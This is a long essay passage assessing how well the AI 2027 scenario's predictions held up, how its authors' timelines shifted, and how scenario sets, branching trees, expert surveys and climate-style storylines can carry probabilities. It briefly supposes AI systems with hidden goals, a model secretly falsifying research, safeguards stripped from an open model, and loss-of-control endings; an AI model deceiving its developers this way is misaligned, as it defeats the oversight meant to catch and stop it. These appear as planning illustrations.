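By August, the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", looked very accurate, but the chapter on mid-2026 looked less so. In that chapter, the Chinese government brings its AI companies together and makes computing power a priority, but the authors had seen no sign of this. They also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had become as secure as the fictional OpenBrain, since neither was yet safe from attack by current AI agents.

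### Outside checks

The team that assigned these grades has the most reason to want good ones. It publishes its spreadsheet, so anyone can repeat the calculations, but the team itself decided which sentences count as predictions, how to weight them and when to drop them.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, one of the outside assessments, judged in autumn 2025 that progress was about one month behind the story. Over the six months since publication, that would be about 83 per cent of the scenario's pace, a more favourable estimate than its own authors gave a few months later.

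The *AI 2027 Tracker* is more systematic. Its creator, who is not affiliated with the authors, extracted 53 predictions and gave each a page with the original claim, the evidence on both sides and what would change the verdict. The verdicts range from "confirmed" to "not yet testable". AI agents collect new evidence every week, and he approves each change. But he checks some of his verdicts against the AI Futures Project's grades, so the two records are not fully independent. In a stricter test, people who had never seen those grades would choose the claims and agree on what counts as a hit before the dates arrived.

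### The record of What 2026 Looks Like

*AI 2027* owes much of its authority to Kokotajlo's earlier scenario. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says that a reader who missed the publication date could take that scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since 2021. He lists three errors. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the scenario predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, about three years earlier than predicted. The predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda never came.

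Both of the misdated events happened sooner than Kokotajlo had expected, while *AI 2027* has so far mostly predicted events too early, so there is no simple rule for correcting his dates. Alexander also gave his verdict before the last year and a half of the period the scenario covers. He was well informed but not impartial, because he belonged to the team he was introducing.

Hindsight also makes the record look better, because in 2021 many people wrote about the future of AI, and readers remember the ones who turned out to be right. A fair estimate of how well the method works would include the other vignettes from the same AI Impacts workshop. Kokotajlo may also have succeeded partly because he chose a subject that few others were watching at the time. By 2025 thousands of investors and researchers were extrapolating the same trends, so he had less of an advantage.

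### Probability forecasts for the same year

Around the time the team was finishing *AI 2027*, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people for numerical forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, analysed the answers together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

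| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
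| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench, and badly on revenue. Part of the revenue error may come from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even a forecaster who knew the true figure, about $6.4 billion, and expected it to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

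*AI 2027* made some of the same mistakes, overestimating both SWE-bench scores and public concern. Its revenue forecast was much closer, though it covered one company instead of three and its forecasters had a few more months of data. These comparisons don't show that either format produced much more accurate numbers than the other.

The survey does allow a kind of scoring that the scenario does not. It asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecaster gave 60 per cent to a rise for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. (OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion.) The Brier score measures such forecasts by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the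 event happened and 0 if not, and averaging the results:

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. On these questions the median forecaster did slightly worse than 0.25, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the story's claim that China would bring its AI companies together by mid-2026, because the story gives no probability for it. The miss is unremarkable if its writers privately thought the claim 30 per cent likely, but they were badly overconfident if they thought it 95 per cent likely.

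But the survey had no question about how far ahead the leading company would be, or whether the first AI agents would disappoint their users. A writer has to decide such things to move a story from one month to the next, so graders can find errors on subjects that nobody thought to survey. They can also check whether events happened in the predicted order.

Neither record shows who is right about when superhuman AI will arrive. Participants who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well overall. Lifland expects it soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI explains that they disagree partly about how much benchmark scores mean, and a year of scores cannot resolve that question.

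### How the forecasts moved

While others checked the story, its authors kept changing their forecasts, which covered different levels of AI capability. An automated coder can replace a company's programmers. A superhuman AI researcher can replace everyone who does AI research there, including the people who decide which experiments to run. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every mental task, which is what the team now means by AGI.

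| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

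The first change came in December 2025, when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) announced a new model that gave later dates. Within days, newspapers reported that the apocalypse had been postponed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The headline of *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), from the Hungarian science site Qubit, says that AI is not developing fast enough and the end of the world must be postponed.

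Besides confusing old modes with new medians, as described earlier, some reports presented a median as the earliest possible date. Qubit wrote that AI would be able to improve itself in the early 2030s "at the earliest", although the forecasters gave a substantial chance to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project replied that it was highly uncertain and could not confidently name a year. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, was more careful. It says that 2027 had been a "most likely" date and that other team members had expected later ones. It also quotes Kokotajlo's summary that things were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story and that his forecasts, already later than 2027 at publication, were now a little later still.

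In November 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained on X that people who call something "AI 2027" and then decide within months that the date is closer to 2030 should rename it, or at least make a correction more prominent than a footnote.

Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder then moved earlier by more than a year in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. In August it moved earlier again, to November 2027. The ranges remained very wide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by April 2030, while Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. The August figures are not quite comparable with the earlier ones. The team had noticed that it had never settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down,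 and decided to assume the fastest technically feasible progress from then on.

On 5 November 2026 METR released a report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. They calculated that AI alone had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which would be five months ahead of the original scenario.

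Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive on the team, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. A forecaster who tracks many quantities will sometimes see a 4 per cent event, but the rest of the model depends on this quantity. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion. The team had concluded in December that its old model's forecasts were several years too early, and in November that the replacement's were too late. It is reasonable for a forecaster to revise in both directions, since one whose revisions always go the same way should have made them sooner. But the size of the changes suggests that the published ranges were too narrow.

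The November forecast also depends heavily on a single report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. OpenAI then published more detailed data about its own research and found, on a similar measure, only a small increase in the rate of progress. The two companies may really differ, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing what Anthropic removed.

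Even people who share the team's worries disagreed about how much to change their minds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and fears that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He also thinks the report should have surprised nobody, noting in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks earlier.

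### Work inside AI companies

The technology writer Ramez Naam made the opposite case in the same month, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He argues that the forecasts rely on benchmarks, and that AI does much worse on the work AI companies give it. In data from Google, models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam says the original *AI 2027* projection is too high by a factor of more than 100.

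Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by the time a generally skilled programmer would need. A specialist who knows the code may be as much as ten times faster, which could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam accepts this and credits the *AI 2027* team with warning that real work might differ from the benchmark.

A constant gap would only delay the scenario's events. A factor of 100 is about seven doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the delay is a little over two years. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend implied. If that continues, the events the scenario places in 2027 will keep moving later.

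Four months is a short time, though, and researchers may give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. The data also come from two companies other than the one METR studied. Naam responds to the METR report too, citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. If extra money caused most of the acceleration, it is not the feedback loop that *AI 2027* describes, and it will last only as long as the money does.

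### The year in the title

The year in the title comes from the plot. It was easy to remember and gave critics something definite to test. But most people who hear a year in a title will assume the authors expect the event that year.

The authors had been open about their doubts. A footnote on the site gave Kokotajlo's later median, and Alexander's announcement had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a still later forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* he gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2034.

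In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the scenario to say that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been their mode (the single most likely year), not their median. They decided against changing the title, which one of them thought would have serious drawbacks as a way to publicise something the team had been saying from the start. They were also planning a second scenario, set around 2032, to show a slower path.

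It is unreasonable to expect readers to work this out for themselves, because in everyday speech "the most likely year" and "the year we expect it" mean the same thing, and most readers never saw the distribution that separates them. A footnote was enough to make the authors' position honest, but not to correct the impression left by a title that millions of people had heard. Explaining the difference in a sentence at the top in April 2025 would have taken almost no effort. By November the explanation looked like a retreat, and Krishnan's complaint shows how easily opponents could use it.

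### The cost of false alarms

A critic of the scenario told the team he worried that if almost nothing in the story had come true by 2028, people might ignore later warnings, even well-founded ones. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect, and Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc have measured it with weather forecasts.

*Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012) describes an experiment in which participants managed a company that keeps roads clear in winter. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a single temperature grew reluctant to act on them. People who also saw the probability of freezing were less affected, made better decisions overall, and trusted the forecast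 more. Telling people when to salt did not improve their decisions on its own, but advice combined with a probability worked best.

LeClerc and Joslyn varied the number of false alarms in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). People who received many false alarms followed the advice less often and made worse decisions than people who received fewer, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast again improved both compliance and decisions.

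Giving a probability helps because people then know in advance that many correct warnings will come to nothing. Suppose salting a road costs £1,000 and leaving an icy road untreated costs £5,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 20 per cent. On nights when the chance is 25 per cent, the manager should always salt, and three times out of four there will be no ice. Someone who was given the probability can see that this result matches the forecasts, whereas someone who heard only "ice tonight" will think the forecaster was wrong on most of those nights.

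The same reasoning supports precautions against an AI catastrophe that will probably not happen in any given year, but the experiments are only a rough guide to how people would respond. Participants saw dozens of forecasts and learned the result of each one immediately, so they could discover that events given a 25 per cent chance happen about a quarter of the time. Readers of *AI 2027* have only one scenario to check, so if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, they will not be able to tell whether the forecasters were unlucky or wrong. The participants also had no political interest in calling the forecaster a fraud.

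## Ways of combining scenarios with probabilities

People in the road-salting experiments coped better with false alarms when the forecast included a probability. *AI 2027* could not simply have included one, because the probability of the whole story would have been close to zero. A writer who wants to explain causes and also give probabilities has to attach the probabilities to something else, such as a branch point in the plot, a broad type of future, or an early event that would show which future is coming. Some groups leave out probabilities and rely on the contrast between several stories.

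### Sets of contrasting scenarios

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote the five futures in *Advanced AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). They started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent. These included whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether anyone knows how to keep very capable systems pursuing their developers' goals, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have signed a binding limit on AI development.

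Each of the nine factors could be true or false, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that did not belong together. For example, they ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments in a world where AI had not sped up AI research. A rule like this specifies two of the nine answers, so it removes a quarter of the worlds, or 128. The team grouped the remaining worlds into about ten clusters, drafted a year-by-year story for each, and revised the drafts after comments from 20 outside experts. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

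A government can use such a set to test a plan. Suppose a ministry wants to build public services on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The plan does well in one of CFG's endings, "A bright winter", where progress stalls and cheap local models flourish. It does badly in "Decentralised mayhem", where a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model and the resulting attacks overwhelm shops and local governments. The two stories are identical until mid-2027, so the ministry can see which development would make a sensible plan dangerous.

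The set does not show how much to worry about that development. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think seriously about every future. Readers may supply their own likelihoods, and someone who counts endings might give "Loss of control" a 10 per cent chance because it is one of ten, but that figure would reflect only how the team divided up its stories.

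The choice of stories can also mislead. The team says it left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more for policy, not because such worlds are unlikely. This is a good reason when the aim is to find weaknesses in a policy, but a reader who sees open models repeatedly end in disaster may mistake this pattern for a finding about open models.

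The British government uses a similar method. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that officials have used to test policies across departments. For the original set, the office chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task. They leave out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

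The office treats likelihoods as outside its scope and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Yet it makes probability judgements in its key findings, where it says that AI will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies will probably still dominate the most advanced AI. An official deciding how much to spend on a precaution would want to know whether "likely" means 60 or 95 per cent.

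The office's five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so nobody could divide a total probability of 100 per cent among them. The office expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, or to move from one to another. This expectation is realistic, but anyone who wanted to assign probabilities to the scenarios would first have to redefine them so that only one could come true.

### Branching trees

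A tree of scenarios has a common beginning and splits where events could go different ways. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo argues that this would remedy false certainty, because readers who could see the other paths would not mistake one for a prediction. The two endings were a start on such a tree, and his team was working on two more branches.

The contest for alternative scenarios was supposed to produce many more, but it drew only about 15 entries, most of them weak. This may be because writing a scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is a lot of work for a chance at a prize. Kokotajlo adds that knowledgeable people rarely write scenarios because they are busy building AI or trying to make it safe, and because they can't be criticised later for predictions they never wrote down.

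Even a large team could not write every branch of a scenario. A story that splits in two every six months for three years has 2⁶, or 64, endings. Authors have to cut most of these, and a reader cannot tell whether they cut a branch because it was improbable or dull, or because they ran out of time.

Putting probabilities on the forks of a tree helps readers compare ways of reducing the risk. Suppose a company's AI has hidden goals. There is a 40 per cent chance that the staff discover them, and if they do, an 80 per cent chance that the company stops using the AI. The chance that it stops for this reason is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. Better testing that raised the chance of discovery to 60 per cent would increase this to 48 per cent, while a law that made the company certain to stop after a discovery would increase it to only 40 per cent. Neither a story about the discovery nor a single figure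 for the risk would show that better testing does more good here.

A scenario tree covers only futures that share the events before its first fork. If there is just a 10 per cent chance that AI takes over AI research by the date in the story, the route above has a total probability of 3.2 per cent, and the tree leaves out the other 90 per cent of futures. *AI 2027* has this problem because both its endings assume the same extraordinary year. A fork in 2025 would help readers more than another in late 2027.

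### Asking experts which scenario will come true

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems by itself. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

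Read strictly, the rapid scenario would be false if any one item on its list failed to happen. FRI avoided this problem by asking which scenario would best match the world. If AI did everything on the list except cure cancer, most people would still choose "rapid". Each scenario therefore stands for all the futures that are closer to it than to the other two, and together those futures can have a substantial probability.

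FRI left the panel to decide which scenario matches best. It asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger, they predicted on average that 23 per cent would choose rapid progress and 28 per cent slow progress, which leaves 49 per cent for moderate progress.

These figures are expected shares of a vote, which need not equal the probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose one expert is sure that AI progress will fall between the slow and moderate scenarios, and that 30 per cent of the panel will vote for slow. Another thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that progress stalls and everyone votes for slow, and a 70 per cent chance that nobody does. If the second expert gives her average expectation, both answer 30 per cent, although they expect very different futures. FRI first published the results as probabilities and changed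 the wording after critics, including titotal, objected.

The vote may be hard to interpret. AI might write excellent novels while robots still struggle in kitchens, and panellists would have to decide which matters more. They already disagree about what AI can do today. One critic thought the slow scenario assumed far too much progress, since it includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes and AI that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected less had no slower option to choose. One of the survey report's co-authors replied that "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some people believed AI had already reached this level. If experts looking at the same systems disagree this much, a vote in 2030 will partly depend on how they read the descriptions.

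The format of a question can affect the answers more than its content does. In a 2023 FRI survey about human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other rare events. In Tetlock's exercises, people's answers added up to more than 100 per cent. The LEAP question at least prevents this by making people consider all the scenarios together.

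*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, used similar scenarios to ask how progress in AI would affect the American economy. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the economists gave moderate progress an average probability of 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. That leaves 39 per cent for slow progress.

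The researchers also asked what would happen to the economy in each scenario. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the economists' forecasts for the share of American adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050. The share was 62.6 per cent in 2025. The median forecast for 2050 was 59.2 per cent after slow progress, 57 after moderate progress and 55 after rapid progress. Weighting these by the economists' probabilities gives a rough overall forecast:

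0.39 × 59.2 + 0.47 × 57 + 0.14 × 55 = 57.6 per cent

A reader can change the weights without asking the economists anything new. Someone who gives rapid progress 60 per cent and the other two scenarios 20 per cent each would get 56.2 per cent. This separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what it will do to jobs.

For this question, however, the forecasts differ surprisingly little between scenarios. The medians for slow and rapid progress are only 4.2 points apart, while economists' uncertainty within the rapid scenario runs from 45.5 to 61 per cent. The top of that range is higher than the median for slow progress. Even an economist certain that AI would progress rapidly would be very unsure how it would affect employment. A government worried about jobs might learn more from several stories about how employers and workers respond to rapid progress than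 from another estimate of its speed.

### Questions that show which future is coming

Panellists will not vote on the LEAP scenarios until the end of 2030, and many decisions have to be made before then. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to get information sooner. Scenario planners imagine distant futures but rarely estimate how likely they are, while forecasters do best on narrow questions about the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested that planners write several contrasting scenarios and attach to each a set of short-term questions with clear answers. Forecasters would estimate the probabilities of those answers, and the answers would suggest which scenario the world is moving towards.

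A good question has an answer that would be much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose a planner gives a 25 per cent chance to a scenario in which AI takes over AI research early. She asks whether, by the end of next year, a leading company will let AI choose most of its experiments. She puts the chance at 60 per cent if the early scenario is under way and 20 per cent if it isn't. The overall chance is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 30 per cent.

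If the company hands over the choice, the probability of the early scenario rises to 0.15 ÷ 0.30, or 50 per cent. If the year ends and it has not, the probability falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14 per cent. If forecasters see new evidence before the year ends and raise their estimate for the question from 30 to 45 per cent, the planner's probability for the early scenario should rise to about 30 per cent, assuming the evidence affects it only through this question. A question about whether AI companies' revenue will grow would be much less useful, because revenue would probably grow in every scenario she is considering.

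The scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) already contain numbers that could serve as indicators. They start from a score of 0.75 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, at the end of 2024. The slower scenarios assume gains of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year, whereas "Take-off" reaches 1.21 by the end of 2025. The real score was 1.13, according to Epoch AI. This favours the faster scenarios, but it should not have surprised many forecasters. The median forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, was 1.21, the same as in "Take-off", CFG's most extreme scenario.

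The score also cannot distinguish CFG's "Arms race" from its "Diplomacy", because the two follow the same path on RE-Bench up to 2027. They differ politically, and questions about politics are harder to write. Forecasters can easily settle whether two governments have signed a treaty, but not whether either intends to keep it. Someone who chooses questions because they are easy to score may get precise forecasts but miss the question that matters.

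Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on risks from AI, tried a similar combination. They wrote four scenarios set in 2030 and asked professional forecasters and subject experts related questions at a workshop. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered each question on average, and the organisers warn against treating the results as authoritative. A planner with four scenarios and ten questions for each needs forecasters to answer 40 questions and keep revising their answers, which is a lot of unpaid work for busy experts.

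Forecasters can also estimate how likely one step in a story is, given the step before it. METR (2025) and FRI asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. This question isolates the step in *AI 2027* that its critics doubt most, and people who think 2027 is far too early can still answer it. But if AI does not match top researchers by 2027, nobody can score the answers.

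### The climate comparison

Climate scientists were arguing about probabilities for scenarios long before *AI 2027*. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* but gave no probabilities for them. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* that policymakers need to know how likely a bad outcome is and would make their own guesses if experts gave no estimates.

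Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate*. They argued that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated measurements, and that nobody can measure how often societies choose one path of development over another. Emissions also depend on what people decide after reading the scenarios. A government that hears there is an 80 per cent chance of high emissions might cut them or conclude that cutting them is hopeless.

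The IPCC has usually compromised by giving probabilities for how the climate will respond to a scenario, but not for the scenario itself. Its 2021 report estimated that an intermediate emissions pathway would lead to 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. Physics provides a much stronger basis for that range than anyone has for estimating how likely governments are to follow the pathway. The economic survey by Karger and colleagues has the same structure, though its forecasts within each scenario rest on judgement instead of physics.

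Schneider's warning about guesses proved right in the case of RCP8.5, a pathway with very high emissions, named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading*, point out that researchers designed it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Many scientific papers and news reports nevertheless described it as what would happen without new climate policies. The pathway assumes that the world will burn about five times as much coal by 2100, which looked less and less plausible as clean energy became cheaper.

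Christopher Schwalm and colleagues (2020) defended the use of RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 had stayed very close to the pathway, and argued that it was still the best match up to the middle of the century. A scenario can therefore be useful for one period and misleading for another. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

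RCP8.5 and *AI 2027* both present a future chosen, for stated reasons, from the more extreme part of the range, and many people then heard about it as the expected one. Leaving out a probability did not keep readers neutral in either case. Readers made this mistake about RCP8.5 even though climate scientists had lower pathways to show beside it. CFG lists the IPCC's later scenarios, which combine stories about society with numerical models, among the examples it drew on. The experience with RCP8.5 might be a reason for it to also put a rough likelihood on any scenario that journalists are likely to quote alone.

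In *Storylines* (2018), Theodore Shepherd and colleagues defend the use of stories without probabilities. They define a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of how past events unfolded or how future events plausibly could. For example, a researcher might take a storm that once flooded a city and work out what the same storm would do in a warmer climate. She asks what would drive the storm, whether those causes are plausible and what would fail in the city, without estimating how likely the storm is.

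Shepherd and colleagues argue that this makes people more aware of a risk because they find events easier to think about than probabilities. It also lets a planner start from a weakness, such as a hospital on low ground, and work backwards to the weather that would expose it. And it guards against false precision where climate models disagree, for example about how storm tracks will shift.

An AI company could use storylines in the same way. It could suppose that its safety team finds strong evidence on a Friday night that its best model has been falsifying research, and work out who would hear about it, who could shut the model down and how long that would take. If nobody has the authority to act before Monday, that is worth fixing whatever the probability of this exact scenario. But the method is more reliable in climate science, because the laws of physics rule out many of the storms a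 writer might imagine. No equally well-tested theory limits what a future AI might do, so a writer can make almost any chain of events look consistent.

### Planning for several scenarios at once

Some faults are easy to fix in every future, but most plans help more in some futures than in others. Suppose a government must choose between policy A, a crash programme to prepare for the early arrival of very powerful AI, and policy B, which builds up the government's expertise more slowly. The scores show how much good each policy would do, and all the figures are invented.

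| Scenario | Probability | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 25% | 10 | 6 |
| Middle | 50% | 2 | 5 |
| Late arrival | 25% | 0 | 4 |
| Weighted average | | 3.5 | 5 |

An official who has read only a story about early arrival will choose policy A, which scores 10 in that scenario, while policy B scores 6. To take account of all three scenarios, she multiplies each policy's score in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adds the results. Policy A gets 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0, or 3.5, and policy B gets 0.25 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 4, or 5. Policy B is better on average, although it is worse in the scenario she found convincing.

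The probabilities do not have to be exact. If the middle scenario stays twice as likely as the late one, policy A is the better choice only when the chance of early arrival is above about 45 per cent. An adviser who puts that chance at 15 per cent and one who puts it at 35 per cent can therefore agree on the policy.

Without probabilities, the official might choose the policy with the better worst case. That is also B, whose lowest score is 4, while A's is 0. But the result depends heavily on which scenarios someone has written. If a colleague adds a far-fetched future in which B does harm and scores −5 while A scores 0, an official following this rule would switch to A, however improbable that future is. The weighted average would hardly change if the new scenario had a probability of 1 per cent.

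In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026), a philosopher who studies risks to humanity, makes the general case for planning across many possible arrival dates for transformative AI. He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of years. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science and technology. He gives an 80 per cent chance that AI will start to transform the world between 3 and 100 years from now, with a median of 2038.

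Even people known for expecting AI soon have wide probability distributions for when it will arrive. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 by American presidential term. It gave a 28 per cent chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every mental task during the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after that and 24 per cent for later. The next term was the most likely, but someone who planned only for that term would have had a 65 per cent chance of being unprepared. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier, so the weights would now be different, but the reason for using them still holds.

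The later AI arrives, the less the world will resemble today's. *Broad Timelines* suggests that by 2035 a financial crash might have led to new leading companies, China might have its own advanced chip industry or have invaded Taiwan, and high unemployment might have made voters demand strict rules. A policy that depends on today's companies and politicians could then be useless. *AI 2040: Plan A* has the same problem, because it sets out a detailed plan for a decade whose first steps depend on particular governments acting soon.

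Planning for late arrival also makes slow projects worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence, and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving within that time. Writing a book therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have if AI were certain to arrive later. Founding a field of research or training students can be worth even more because the benefits grow over time.

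A commenter on Ord's post accepted most of this but thought that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. The commenter saw perhaps a 25 per cent chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five. In this view, early arrival is more dangerous, so good work makes more difference if AI comes early. Early arrival is also easier to plan for, because less will have changed. And work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, whereas the reverse is less often true.

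Both of the commenter's main points can change the result in the table. Policy A has the higher average if a given amount of good matters more than two and a half times as much when AI arrives early. It also has the higher average if much of its work carries over to later dates. With scores of 4 and 3 in the middle and late scenarios instead of 2 and 0, its average is 5.25. Ord and his critic could therefore agree on every probability and still recommend different plans, because they disagree about the scores.

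In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society will be least prepared. He thinks governments still give early arrival too little weight. But he rejects the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, and would rather have different people specialise in different arrival dates. An individual can then commit fully to one scenario, as long as others cover the rest.

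A government has to plan for early arrival itself, because some precautions work only if they are ready in time. Officials who expect to need a retraining programme in the 2030s can spend a few years studying what it should contain, but they need to decide who has the authority to order a company to switch off a dangerous AI before one appears. If early arrival has a 25 per cent chance, they probably won't have needed to decide so soon, but deciding now takes little effort and a late decision could do great harm.
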